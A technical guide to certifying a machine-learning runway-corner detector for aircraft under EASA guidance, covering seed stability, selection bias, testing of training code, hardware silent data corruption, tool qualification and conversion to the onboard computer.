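*Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) gives a formal version of the property. A learning algorithm is seed-stable, with tolerances ε and δ, if changing the seed is unlikely to change any test prediction by much. It also proves that a small enough variance of the predictions across seeds guarantees this. For the detector, suppose that the position of one corner in one picture has a standard deviation σ of 0.5 pixels across seeds. Chebyshev's inequality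 then limits how often two networks trained with different seeds can disagree by ε pixels or more:

P(disagreement ≥ ε) ≤ 2σ² / ε²

For ε = 3 pixels, the bound is 0.5 / 9, or about 5.6%. The true figure is usually far lower, but the bound holds even if some networks occasionally predict that the corner is on a taxiway.

The number of runs limits what the team can claim. If ten runs with different seeds all meet the requirement, then with 95% confidence up to 26% of seeds could still fail it. Lowering that bound to about 3% takes 100 runs. Few teams would train a large model 100 times, but if a detector trains in a day on one GPU, several GPUs could finish the runs in a few weeks. *Problems and Opportunities* came with a survey of how common repeated training was. According to Pham's conference summary, only 19.5% of recent papers used several identical runs.

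EASA says that applicants "may" consider random initialisation under LM-11, so an applicant could treat it as optional and vary only the data. I doubt this would work, because changing the data also changes the path of training. If the team removes one airport and the score falls by 0.4 points, they need to know whether two runs on the full data with different seeds would also differ by that much. An analysis of disturbances to the data is therefore useful only if it includes repeated runs with different seeds.

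### Choosing the best run

A team that has trained ten detectors will naturally want to fly the best one. Choosing by validation score is normal practice, but it makes the score misleading. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average

∫ x · 10 · φ(x) · Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

standard deviations above the mean, where φ is the bell curve's density and Φ is the probability of a value below x. The best of 2 is 0.56 standard deviations above, and the best of 100 is 2.51. The bell curve is a fair approximation here. Of the 28 image-classification distributions that Coakley and Gundersen examined, 16 were consistent with it and 10 of the others departed only mildly.

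Suppose that the detectors get all four corners right in 96.0% of validation images on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of ten will then score about 96.8%. Part of the advantage is real, and part is luck with those particular images. If real differences between the networks have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and luck has one of 0.4 (which combine to 0.5), the real advantage is

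1.54 × 0.3² / 0.5 ≈ 0.28 points

The chosen detector should score about 96.3% on new images of equal difficulty, which is better than a typical run but half a point below its validation score. The team can learn this only from test images that were not used to choose the detector.

Testing all ten networks on the test images and flying the winner would recreate the problem, because the test set would then have done the job of the validation set. Cima and colleagues allow that a team may evaluate several models on the test set, but say that it must control this carefully or risk invalidating its guarantees. They also note that bounds on performance depend on the number of training and validation cycles and not on how each was run. For k candidates and n independent images, a standard bound on the difference between measured and true accuracy, at 95% confidence, is

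√( ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n) )

With 18,000 images, it is 1.0 point for one candidate, 1.3 for ten and 1.7 for a thousand. The penalty grows slowly, but only an honest count of the candidates gives the right figure. (The images from nine airports aren't independent, so the real margins are wider.)

Unrecorded runs are the main risk. If each run has a 10% chance of meeting a requirement, an engineer who tries ten seeds has a 65% chance of getting at least one pass, and the record of the passing run alone will look sound. Coakley and Gundersen recount a case from research on finding names in text. Two systems had published scores of 90.94% and 91.21%, but when Reimers and Gurevych reran both with many seeds, the system with the lower published score did better. A simple protection is to write down the seeds, the number of runs and the selection rule before training starts, and to keep the results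 of every run.

The team could also combine the networks instead of choosing one. Bagging, the method in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, averages the predictions of many models trained on resampled data, so the result depends less on any one seed. But on an aircraft, five networks would need five times the computation for each of the ten pictures processed every second.

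### Is exact repetition worth it?

The best argument for exact repetition is that it checks the records. If the team reruns training from the archived images, scripts and settings and the hash of the resulting weights matches that of the weights in service, the archive is almost certainly complete and correct. If the recorded script were one revision out, or someone had left 200 images off the manifest, the hash would differ. Checking only for similar accuracy would miss both mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* builds on this idea with a scheme in which an auditor repeats a training run to check it. The scheme succeeded between every pair of three GPU models.

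Deterministic training also makes debugging easier. *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with Vitamin-E* (2026) points out that without determinism, rerunning the same program on the same input may give a different result, and a failure that depends on timing may disappear. Qiang and colleagues make a similar argument about diagnosing training that becomes unstable. A team can also use exact repetition to confirm that a change such as tidying a script had no effect, by checking that the hash stays the same.

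Using the same seed helps much less with changes that are supposed to have an effect, including the corrected labels. The wrong labels affect 4,000 of the 84,000 training images, so about 79% of batches of 32 contain at least one. Even with the same seed, the old and new runs would diverge within the first few steps and then differ roughly as much as two runs with different seeds. To measure the effect of the correction, the team needs several runs on each version of the labels. With ten runs on each version and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.22 points. The displaced-threshold fault is 300 metres on the ground, which is large enough to detect with fewer runs.

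The argument against requiring exact repeatability is that it adds little to the safety of the network in service. The network's weights are frozen, so it marks the same corners whether or not its training can be repeated. Cima and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model may not be fully deterministic, because of parallel hardware and rounding, but set the matter aside because it doesn't affect their conclusions about performance guarantees. Exact repetition would also reproduce any mistakes in the training. For example, training on guideline 2's labels a second time would give the same detector with the same 16-metre error.

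For a network of this size, exactly repeating a training run on one GPU takes few resources and seems worth doing just to check the records. It provides no evidence for LM-11, so repeated runs with different seeds should come first if the budget doesn't cover both.

The team also can't count on being able to repeat the training exactly forever. An airliner can stay in service for decades, but GPU models, drivers and framework releases go out of support much sooner, and the hash will probably stop matching when the team replaces the old machine. The team can prepare by agreeing on a tolerance with EASA while both the old and new hardware still run, and by keeping the weights from the end of every pass. The 100 copies take up 2 gigabytes at 20 megabytes each, and an investigator can examine any of them years later without repeating the training.

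## Testing training code that never flies

Repeating a training run exactly also repeats any mistakes in the program. To find them, the detector's team has to test the loader, loss function, training script and evaluation script as software, although none of them goes on the aircraft. No learning objective in Issue 02, EASA's non-binding guidance of March 2024, directly calls for such tests. The need comes from LM-03, because a team that wants credit from a tool has to show that the tool works.

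Testers check flight software against requirements that have known right answers. Training code has few such answers, since nobody knows what the 5 million weights should be. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) separates crash bugs, which stop the program, from silent bugs, which produce no obvious symptom. It concludes that no universal check can find every silent bug, because the correct result depends on the function, the data and the context. Testers therefore use small cases that a person can work out by hand, or compare two calculations that should agree.

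### Where the silent faults are

Deep-learning frameworks contain defects. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* (2025) cites a study by Chen and colleagues of 800 defects from four popular frameworks. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) identified 34 kinds of symptom and 28 root causes in bug reports from frameworks that spread work over many processors. Deep-learning compilers, which rewrite a model's operations to run faster, have been studied less than libraries and user code, according to *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026).

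Counts like these don't measure how likely a particular training run is to hit a defect, but they can help a team choose which features to avoid. The detector trains on one GPU, so its team doesn't need the distributed code. The team can also leave the compiler off unless it needs the speed.

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) examines where real silent bugs occur, using two public collections. The first has 28 PyTorch bugs from Stack Overflow, of which 13 stop the program, 6 are really questions, and 9 are silent. The second has 18 silent training errors gathered for TrainCheck, a tool that learns rules from correct training runs and checks new runs against them. (TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 such errors within one training step.) Of the 27 silent bugs, 21 were outside the model, in places such as the training loop, the data pipeline, the distributed code and the metrics. One program shuffled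 the images and their labels separately. The collections are small and Gwardys classified the bugs, but a team that tests only its network would probably miss most of its silent bugs.

### A loader that moves every label

Suppose the detector's loader cuts a window of 1,024 by 1,016 pixels from each camera image, halves it to 512 by 508, and adds four blank rows to make the 512 by 512 pixels that the network takes as input. The resize function's image code puts all four rows at the bottom, but its label code is written for two rows at the top and two at the bottom. The label code therefore adds 2 to the vertical position of every corner, which puts every label two pixels too low.

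The network learns the shift along with everything else. If a corner is really at row y and the network's own error is e, it marks the corner at row y + 2 + e. The same loader prepares the test images, so the test label is at y + 2, and the evaluation script calculates

(y + 2 + e) − (y + 2) = e

The fault does not affect the score. On the aircraft, separately written software converts the network's answer back to the full image without subtracting 2, so the error is 2 + e. Two pixels in the small image are four in the full image, which exceeds the 3-pixel limit.

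EASA's guidance on independent data sets (DM-07-5) covers which data points each set contains. A team can follow it completely and still use the same faulty function to load all three sets.

### Tests of single functions

A unit test runs one function by itself on an input with a known answer. For the resize function, the tester makes a black window with a white block covering columns 600 and 601 and rows 400 and 401, and labels the block (600, 400). After the function halves the window, one white pixel should remain at column 300, row 200, and the label should be (300, 200). The faulty function returns the label (300, 202), so the test fails.

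The expected answer has to come from the picture or from arithmetic on paper. If a developer runs the function, sees (300, 202) and pastes it into the test as the right answer, the test will always pass. A test that checks only the output size also passes despite the fault. Some resize functions measure positions from the edge of a pixel and others from its centre, which here moves a label by a quarter of a pixel. A tolerance of half a pixel accepts both conventions and still catches the fault.

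Another loader test detects whether images and labels have been shuffled separately. The tester gives each image a uniform brightness and a label equal to its number, so image 17 has a brightness of 17 and a label of 17, then shuffles them and checks that every brightness still matches its label.

The loss function needs to be tested on more than one image. The detector's loss is the average squared distance between predicted and labeled corners, so if one corner is off by 3 pixels horizontally and 4 vertically and the other three are exact, the loss should be 25/4 = 6.25. A subtler fault occurs when predictions and labels are stored in arrays of different shapes and the framework stretches both to fit, comparing every prediction with every label. If the predictions are 1 and 3 and the labels are 1 and 3, the loss should be 0, but the faulty code averages 0, 4, 4 and 0 and returns 2. With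 only one of these images, the correct and faulty code both return 0, so the test would miss the fault.

A test of the training loop needs at least two steps, because PyTorch adds each new gradient to the previous one unless the script clears it. Suppose a model has one weight w = 3, an input of 2, a label of 5 and a learning rate of 0.05. The loss is (2w − 5)² and its gradient is 4(2w − 5), which is 4 at the start. The first step gives w = 2.8 and the second gives 2.68. A script that doesn't clear the gradient also gives 2.8 after the first step, but 2.48 after the second. TrainCheck's collection includes a real case of this mistake.

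### Checking the gradient

Training moves each weight according to the gradient that the framework calculates. Gradient checking compares that value with a direct measurement, the central difference:

(L(w + h) − L(w − h)) / 2h

The tester raises one weight by a small amount h and records the loss, then lowers the weight to h below its original value and records the loss again. In the one-weight example with h = 0.01, the two losses are 1.0404 and 0.9604. Their difference divided by 0.02 is 4, which matches the formula. Code with a missing factor of 2 would report a gradient of 2.

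The one-sided estimate (L(w + h) − L(w)) / h has an error of about h·L″/2. The central difference, which measures the loss on both sides of w, is more accurate because the L″ terms cancel, leaving an error of about h²·L‴/6. A smaller h reduces this error but increases the rounding error, which grows roughly as 1/h because the two losses become almost equal. In double precision, the best h for weights of ordinary size is near 10⁻⁵, and the two gradients should agree to about ten digits. In single precision they agree to only four or five, which makes small mistakes hard to see. Gwardys's tool compares the gradients on a double-precision copy of the model.

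Checking all 5 million weights this way would take 10 million calculations of the loss. A cheaper test moves all the weights at once along a random direction v and compares the result with the gradient g in that direction:

(L(w + hv) − L(w − hv)) / 2h ≈ g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₙvₙ

The gradient check takes two calculations, and if any layer's gradient is wrong by a measurable amount, the computed gradient and the central difference will almost certainly disagree. Correct code can also fail the check near a kink, where the slope changes abruptly. For example, a common network operation outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and a central difference taken exactly there gives 0.5. Repeating the check at other random points usually shows whether the code is at fault.

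A gradient check can pass even when the loss is wrong or the labels are shifted, because the gradient can still be correct for that loss and those labels. The check's double-precision copy of the code may also use different numerical routines from the real training code.

### Tests of a whole training run

The best-known test of a whole run is to train on a tiny data set, perhaps eight images. A network with 5 million weights should memorise them easily, so a loss that stays high means something is broken. To measure how well this test detects faults, Gwardys put 17 kinds of silent fault into 103 models and counted a detection only when the healthy version of the same model passed. The table gives some of the detection rates. The smoke test runs a single training step and checks that the loss is finite, and the training monitor checks for symptoms such as vanishing gradients over 100 steps.

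| Planted fault | torchtest2 (18 checks) | Training monitor | Fitting one batch | Smoke test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients that are not numbers | 96% | 76% | 98% | 0% |
| Learning rate of zero | 96% | 77% | 89% | 0% |
| A layer that the model never uses | 96% | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Half of the input never reaches the model | 96% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| A layer meant to stay fixed still trains | 89% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
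| Images in a batch affect each other | 65% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Dropout stays on after training | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| All 17 kinds | 78% | 43% | 24% | 3% |

Fitting one batch finds faults that prevent any learning, but it misses faults that still let the loss fall. For example, a detector that sees only the left half of each picture can still memorise eight pictures. The figure for dropout in the first column is low because torchtest2 reports some dropout faults as warnings rather than failures. Counting both raises it to 73%.

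The tool's author also chose the faults, which favours the tool. A frozen version did equally well (78%) on 191 models not used in its development, while fitting one batch found 22%. But planted faults are not a sample of real ones, and most of the real silent bugs were outside the model, where these checks can't detect them. The checks are still worth running because they take a median of one second per model.

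A known-answer run covers more of the surrounding code. The team trains on a few hundred images for 50 steps with a fixed seed and deterministic operations, and stores the loss at each step and the hash of the final weights. It repeats the run and compares the results after every change to a script, library, driver or machine. A mismatch may come only from rounding differences, which typically start around the seventh digit and grow, whereas a change in the calculation itself often shows in the first few steps.

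The stored answer is whatever the code produced on the day the team stored it. If the resize fault was already there, the run passes until someone corrects the fault, and then it fails. The run also tests only the code it reaches. If the learning rate is supposed to drop after 60 passes through the data, a 50-step run never gets there, so the team needs a shortened schedule that includes the drop.

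A team can check its training code without relying on its earlier results by training the same model in two frameworks. The developer copies the same starting weights into PyTorch and TensorFlow, gives both the same batch, and compares the losses and gradients after one step. Cima and colleagues write that practitioners will "unanimously confirm" that models can behave differently when moved between frameworks. The two versions of an operation may handle edge cases differently or give a default setting different meanings. Many differences will therefore be harmless, but someone has to explain each one. After thousands of steps, rounding alone will have made the two networks diverge, so only average accuracy over several seeds is worth comparing.

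Two frameworks on one GPU may also call the same numerical library, so a fault in the library would affect both. Running one framework on a CPU avoids this. But if both use the team's data loader, both will train on the shifted labels, and comparing their results won't reveal the error.

### Relations between runs

Some tests need no known answer at all, only two runs whose results must be related in a known way. Testers call these metamorphic tests. For the detector's training, useful relations include the following:

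- Doubling the loss and halving the learning rate leaves plain gradient descent unchanged, because the two factors cancel.
- A batch of 32 images gives the same average gradient as two batches of 16, apart from rounding, if no layer uses statistics of the whole batch.
- Training for 50 steps gives the same weights as training for 25, saving, reloading and training for 25 more. A script that forgets to save part of the optimiser's state fails this test.
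- Replacing one image in a batch leaves the trained network's answers for the other images unchanged.

Gwardys found a real bug with the last of these. GCViT, an image model in the widely used timm library, assigned some intermediate results to the wrong images, so its output for one image depended on which others were in the batch. The outputs changed by up to 0.01, against an average size of 0.21, while those of a comparable model without the bug changed by no more than 10⁻⁷. A detector with this bug would be tested in batches of 32 but process one image at a time in flight, so its test score would come from a different calculation than the one used in flight.

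Such tests need a tolerance. The dependence measured in another model, LowFormer, was 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ of the output scale, and it disappeared when Gwardys turned off a reduced-precision mode for GPU convolutions.

The choice of relation determines whether the test finds the error. If the tester mirrors the picture from left to right, the faulty resize function passes, because its error is vertical. Turning the picture upside down exposes the error. A corner at row 400 of the window moves to row 615, so the two labels should be 200 and 307.5 after halving, which add up to 507.5. The faulty function gives 202 and 309.5, which add up to 511.5.

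| Test | Result with the faulty resize function | Does the test find the fault? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit test with a white block | Label two rows below the white pixel | Yes |
| Gradient check | Correct gradient for the wrong labels | No |
| Fitting eight images | Network memorises the shifted corners | No |
| Known-answer run | Loss differs from the stored one | Only if the team stored the answer before the fault appeared |
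| Second framework | Loss differs at the first step | Only if the second framework has its own loader |
| Picture mirrored left to right | Labels agree | No |
| Picture turned upside down | Labels add up to 4 too many | Yes |
| Score on test images from the same loader | Normal score | No |
| Score against the original label files | Every corner about 4 pixels low in the full image | Yes |

The last test is the one worth making permanent. Its evaluation script reads the labels from the original files, uses its own code to convert the network's outputs to full-image positions, and reports the average signed error as well as the average distance. A constant shift remains in the signed average after random errors mostly cancel.

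### Planting faults in the evaluation script's input

The evaluation script can hide faults in everything else, so it should be tested the most carefully. The tester can do this without a neural network, using a file of invented answers with known faults, because the tester knows the correct score from making the file. The first row of this table is a control with no fault.

| Requirement for the script | Invented answers | Expected report |
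| --- | --- | --- |
| E1: Reports no error when there is none | The correct labels | Average error 0, nothing missing |
| E2: Reports distances correctly | Every corner 3 pixels right and 4 down | Average error 5.00 pixels |
| E3: Counts a missing answer as a failure | 540 of the 18,000 answers deleted | 3% missing |
| E4: Reports each airport separately | One airport's answers shifted by 20 pixels | Errors at that airport only |
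| E5: Rejects invalid numbers | One corner position that is not a number | Stops and names the image |

A script that skips pictures without an answer passes E1 and E2 but fails E3. Without E5, a script might also skip the invalid picture, or it might produce an average that isn't a number, which someone would at least notice.

All these tests run the real script on a full-size file, so they also check that the script can handle 18,000 images. They can't show that the labels are correct, because the tester assumed they were correct when making the file.

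### Processors that compute wrong results

All of this assumes that the processor does the arithmetic correctly. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes silent data corruption, in which a hardware fault produces an incorrect result without raising an error. The corruption can bypass error-correcting memory. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that such corruption disrupted the training of Google's Gemini language models about every one to two weeks, and that Meta recorded six incidents in a 54-day run.

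The detector's training is tiny compared with Meta's run, which used about 16,000 GPUs and had six incidents in 54 days, or one per 144,000 GPU-days. At that rate, a one-day run on one GPU would have about a 1 in 144,000 chance of an incident. The true rate is probably higher, since the count excludes corruption that went unnoticed. Faults are also unlikely to be spread evenly across GPUs, and a team whose only GPU is defective could have errors in every run.

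The effect of a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. In single precision, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes the value by about 12 parts in 100 million. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into 1.7 × 10³⁸, which usually makes the training run fail immediately and prompts an investigation.

*TrainSDC* found that some errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates, and that the largest immediate deviation isn't always the most harmful. This can happen with Adam, a common optimiser, which divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Each new value usually counts for 0.1% of that average. If a fault makes one gradient a million times too large, the immediate step is only about three times the learning rate, but the average is now about a billion times too high. The weight barely moves until the average falls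 back, which takes around 20,000 steps, or eight passes through the detector's training images. If the fault occurs in the last few passes, training ends before the weight can recover.

Researchers have tried watching overall training signals, checking selected calculations, looking for faulty devices and duplicating the computation. Duplication takes a lot of compute for a language model, but for the detector it takes one more GPU-day. The team trains twice with the same seed on two GPUs of the same model and compares the hashes after each pass. It uses separate GPUs because two runs on the same defective GPU might contain the same error. If the hashes differ, a third run on another machine shows which run was wrong.

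### The records of training

Under LM-05, the applicant documents the result of the model training. EASA suggests recording the training curves for the loss and error measures, and the model's performance on the validation data, linked to the measures used in the safety assessment.

These records would expose a learning rate of zero or a run that broke down halfway. They would look normal with the faulty resize function, because the loss on shifted labels falls as smoothly as on correct ones. They may even look normal when part of the model has failed. In one of Gwardys's test programs, the model adjusts a noise setting during training. After a few updates the setting becomes NaN (not a number), but another line of code keeps it out of the loss, so the loss stays finite and training continues without the noise.

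The team can also log the size of each layer's gradient, and whether every value is a valid number, at every step, because an average over a hundred steps could hide a single corrupted one. The curves should come with the hash of the weights, so that a reviewer can tell which run they belong to.

LM-05 doesn't cover the test results for the code that wrote the curves. Those belong with the evidence for LM-03.

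### From tests to qualification evidence

At level C, the evaluation script needs at most TQL-5, the lightest tool qualification, and the tests already supply most of the required evidence. Under ED-215, the tool qualification standard, that evidence has three main parts.

The first is a set of operational requirements for the tool, and E1 to E5 are of this kind.

The team then tests the script against these requirements in the environment where it will be used, with the same software versions and the same type of machine. A pass on a developer's laptop isn't enough if the official evaluation runs on a GPU server. Tests that differ from real use can miss faults. An early version of torchtest2 passed its own test suite and a trial on random networks, but raised failures on 21 of 103 healthy real models. Gwardys traced these to seven problems in the tool, none of which the random networks had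 revealed.

The third part is a record of known defects and their effects. If the script counts a runway partly outside the picture as missing, the team records this and explains that the defect can only make the score worse. For libraries the script uses, such as NumPy, someone has to read the published list of open problems and decide whether any affects E1 to E5. This is manageable for the few functions a short script calls, but it would be a very large job for all of PyTorch.

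A failed requirement should stay visible. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* combines manual scores and the percentage of automated checks passed into a single certification score out of 100. That may work as a summary for managers, but a script that fails only E3 would lose a few points, and the score would not show the 540 missed runways.

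The qualification criteria apply less clearly to the data loader, so the team would have to agree with EASA on what evidence to provide. It seems sensible to treat the loader like the evaluation script and include the white-block and upside-down tests in the evidence.

### When the framework changes

An approved detector may need retraining years later, when the original version of PyTorch may no longer run on available machines. EASA gives updating a model with a more recent version of the learning framework as an example of a change of development environment. Issue 02 lists the objectives that apply again after such a change. For the others, the applicant can take credit from the original project's records.

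| Objectives | After a change of development environment |
| --- | --- |
| DA-03 to DA-09: ODD, data quality requirements and other requirements | No change expected |
| DM-01 to DM-07: collecting, labelling, preparing, splitting and verifying data | No new work expected |
| DM-08: final confirmation that the ODD and the data sets are appropriate | Applies |
| LM-01 to LM-16: everything about learning, from the model description to the final check of its verification | Apply |
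| IMP-01 to IMP-12: putting the model on the aircraft computer and verifying it there | Apply |
| DA-02 and DA-10: the constituent's requirements and their verification | Apply |
| CM-01 and QA-01: configuration management and quality assurance | Apply |

LM-03 requires the detector's team to review the credit it takes from its tools and to qualify the evaluation script in the new environment. LM-05 requires new training records. LM-11 requires the team to repeat the stability analysis, which takes another 20 GPU-days at 20 seeds and a day per run. LM-09 requires another evaluation on the test images. If the team then chooses between the old and new networks by their test scores, the standard margin on each score widens from 1.0 to 1.1 points.

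The list does not distinguish a release that fixes one bug from one that replaces half the numerical routines. An applicant could reasonably propose a lighter analysis for a small release, with the known-answer run as evidence, but would need EASA's agreement. EASA's example concerns updating the model, so a team that installs a new PyTorch version for research without changing the approved weights shouldn't have to repeat the objectives.

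The weak point is the assumption that the data needs no new work. A framework update often brings a new image library, which may decode or resize each image slightly differently as the loader feeds it to the network. The stored files and labels are unchanged, so DM-07 isn't due again, yet the network may train on different pixels or on corner labels two rows lower. Before taking credit from the old records, the team can run the old and new loaders on all 120,000 images with the same random crops and compare the hashes of the resulting images and labels. If only the images differ, and by no more than the tolerance agreed for the original project, the credit seems justified. If the labels have moved, the team has to find out which version was right.

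## Moving the trained model onto the aircraft computer

The runway detector is tested as a PyTorch model running on a GPU with 32-bit numbers, but the aircraft computer runs a converted version. The team freezes the weights, exports the model to another file format, perhaps stores its numbers with fewer bits, turns the file into C code and compiles that code for a different processor. Any of these steps can change where the network places a runway corner, so evidence from the training environment applies to the converted model only if the team shows that the steps changed nothing important. Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that the transfer preserve the performance guarantees.

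### Optimising and describing the trained model

Under LM-06, the applicant documents any optimisation that may affect the model's behaviour and assesses its effect. EASA's examples are pruning, which removes weights that contribute little, and quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. The objective covers only optimisations made after training. If the detector's team simulates the rounding from quantisation during training, the validation scores already include its effect.

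EASA also lists the choice of arithmetic, such as a fixed-point format, among the optimisations allowed during implementation. An optimisation that changes the model's behaviour or performance must return to the learning process under LM-06, while one that stays within an agreed tolerance can remain in implementation. The team therefore needs to set a tolerance before it can tell which objective applies.

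The applicant captures a description of the resulting model under LM-15 and validates it under IMP-02. The description should let a programmer who has never seen the training code implement the network correctly. This is difficult partly because frameworks handle details such as padding differently. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) compares how two frameworks pad the edges of an image before max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. The "same" setting in Keras pads only the right and bottom edges, while a padding of 1 in PyTorch pads all four.

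Take a row of five values, 1, 5, 2, 4, 3, and windows of two:

- Keras pairs them as (1, 5), (2, 4), (3, padding) and returns 5, 4, 3.
- PyTorch pairs them as (padding, 1), (5, 2), (4, 3) and returns 1, 5, 4.

Both results have three values, so a size check passes, but the 5 and the 4 have moved one place. Deep in the detector, where one place covers 8 pixels of the network's input, that shift equals 16 pixels in the full camera image. According to Gauffriau and colleagues, the only valid conversion adds a separate padding step before the pooling.

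### Conversion and its tools

Under IMP-01, the applicant writes requirements for the implementation, including processing time, memory and the tolerance for comparing the two models' outputs. Under IMP-03, the applicant passes derived requirements, which come from design decisions, to the safety assessment. For example, if the network takes 80 milliseconds to process a picture, an aircraft at 140 knots moves about 6 metres in that time, and the display software may have to allow for the movement.

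Under IMP-04, the applicant identifies every transformation made after training, along with the software and hardware that carried it out, and validates its effect on the model. The first transformation is usually freezing the model, which removes the gradients and turns the weights into constants. The detector's team then exports it to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a widely used format that describes a network as a graph of operations.

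The team should record the versions of the exporter, code generator and compiler, along with the compiler options. It should also record the ONNX operator set, because the meaning of an operation can change between sets. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counts 18 operator sets by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates to existing operators. A tool that reads the detector's file under the wrong set may produce slightly different results without reporting an error.

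Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, exported two neural networks for helicopters and had to modify the files before any code generator would accept them. They warn against assuming that a converted model is equivalent to the original unless the converter is qualified or has enough service experience, or someone has reviewed both versions.

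IMP-05 applies ordinary development assurance to the inference model, using existing guidance for software, custom chips and multicore processors. EASA says GPUs and other AI accelerators will need new guidance, because existing guidance doesn't cover their internal interference and timing. A detector simple enough to run on a conventional processor doesn't need that new guidance, which is one reason to reduce its numerical precision.

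### What 8-bit rounding does

Storing the detector's 5 million weights in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts them from 20 megabytes to 5. The values passed between layers can shrink too. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so covering the range from −4 to 4 gives a step of

8 / 256 = 0.03125

Rounding to the nearest step of 0.03125 causes an error of at most half a step, about 0.016. For example, 1.30 is 41.6 steps, so the computer stores 42 and later reads it as 1.3125.

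Errors this small can still add up. Suppose one value in the next layer is the sum of 256 such numbers, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1. If every number were off by 0.0156 in the same direction, the sum would be off by 256 × 0.1 × 0.0156 = 0.4. If the errors are random, the sum is typically off by about 0.014, or 28 times less. Worst-case bounds calculated through dozens of layers quickly become too large to use, so teams mostly measure the effect.

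Values outside the range are a bigger danger. The largest number the format can hold is 3.97, so a value of 4.5 is clipped to 3.97, an error of more than 0.5. Engineers usually pick the range by running sample images through the network and recording the values that occur. If none of those images include low sun, the network may clip the values that low sun produces. The sample images are therefore part of the design and belong under configuration control with the training data. They should not come from the test set.

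The output layer also needs care. An 8-bit number representing any position in a 512-pixel picture would have a step of 2 pixels. The rounding error could reach 1 pixel in that picture, or 2 pixels in the full camera image, out of a 3-pixel allowance. Keeping the output layer in higher precision avoids this and adds little overhead.

### Setting and checking a tolerance

Under IMP-06, the applicant verifies that no transformation has adversely altered the model's defined properties. The applicant first lists the properties to preserve, then checks them, taking into account the tolerances from IMP-01.

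Valot and colleagues derive the tolerance from the requirement. The trained model must exceed the requirement by a margin, and the tolerance is the largest change in output after which the model still meets the requirement. Where no simple formula links the tolerance to the margin, they calculate the score for several possible tolerances and choose the largest acceptable one.

For the detector, suppose that all four corners must be within 3 pixels in at least 95% of test images. If conversion never moves a corner by more than 0.5 pixels, every image in which the trained model is within 2.5 pixels will still pass. The team can therefore score the trained model against stricter limits. These figures are invented:

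| Tolerance (pixels) | Limit for the trained model (pixels) | Test images that pass | At least 95%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 96.3% | Yes |
| 0.25 | 2.75 | 95.9% | Yes |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 95.2% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 94.1% | No |

The team sets the tolerance at 0.5 pixels, runs both models on the same images, and records the largest distance between their answers for the same corner. A result of 0.3 pixels passes. If the result is 0.7, the team can no longer rely on the trained model's score and has to use more bits, retrain, or measure the inference model against the labels, though the inference model may still be accurate enough.

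The comparison needs no labels, so the team could run it on 1.2 million unlabelled frames from ordinary flights rather than only on the 18,000 test images. At ten frames a second, this would take the aircraft computer about 33 hours. If no frame exceeded the tolerance, the rule of three would put the rate of frames exceeding it below 1 in 400,000. The real assurance would be weaker because neighbouring frames are so similar.

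EASA expects IMP-06 to require specific methods, such as formal methods (mathematical proof). *TorchLean* (2026) points out that most proof tools read an exported ONNX file and interpret its operations outside the training framework. A proof about the detector would then hold for the network as the tool interpreted it, and the team would still have to show that the C code follows the same interpretation.

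### The choice in IMP-07

Under IMP-07, the applicant identifies the differences between the platforms used to train the model and to verify the inference model, and assesses their possible effect. EASA mentions mathematical libraries and the machine-learning framework as sources of difference. The objective doesn't apply if the applicant completely verifies the model's properties with the inference model on the target platform (the aircraft computer).

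This choice largely determines how much credit the team needs from the training environment.

| What the evidence depends on | If the team analyses the differences | If the team verifies everything on the aircraft computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework, libraries and GPU that ran the trained model on the test images | Yes | No |
| Exporter and code generator | Yes, unless another check covers them | No, because the tests run on their final output |
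| Test images and labels | Yes | Yes |
| Script that calculates the score | Yes | Yes |
| Training records, for claims about reproducibility and learning stability | Yes | Yes |

Fully verifying the model on the target computer removes the need to qualify the tools that would be hardest to qualify. LM-09 still applies, so the team still tests the trained model on the ground, but the safety argument no longer depends on that result. The scoring script and the labels matter as much as before.

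The exemption depends on the word "complete", which EASA doesn't define. The word presumably covers accuracy, stability under small input disturbances (IMP-09) and robustness in adverse conditions (IMP-10). The extra work looks feasible for the detector, because the aircraft computer needs 30 minutes to run the 18,000 test images and 25 hours to run 50 disturbed copies of each. Cima and colleagues' concern about running whole data sets on such hardware applies more to larger networks or to functions that need millions of test cases.

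If the team later moves the approved detector to a new aircraft computer, EASA expects no new data collection or labelling and no change to the operational design domain. The team instead works on the architecture, the derived requirements and the checks on the new platform.

### Testing the converted model

Under IMP-08, the applicant repeats the evaluation on the test images with the inference model, reports the result to the safety assessment, and explains any difference from the earlier metrics.

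An average score can hide most of the changes caused by conversion. If the score drops from 96.3% to 96.1%, the net change is 36 images, but conversion may have introduced 300 errors and corrected 264 others. A list of the 300 images with new errors would show whether they share an airport or a lighting condition. The team should also choose the conversion settings on validation images, to keep the test set independent.

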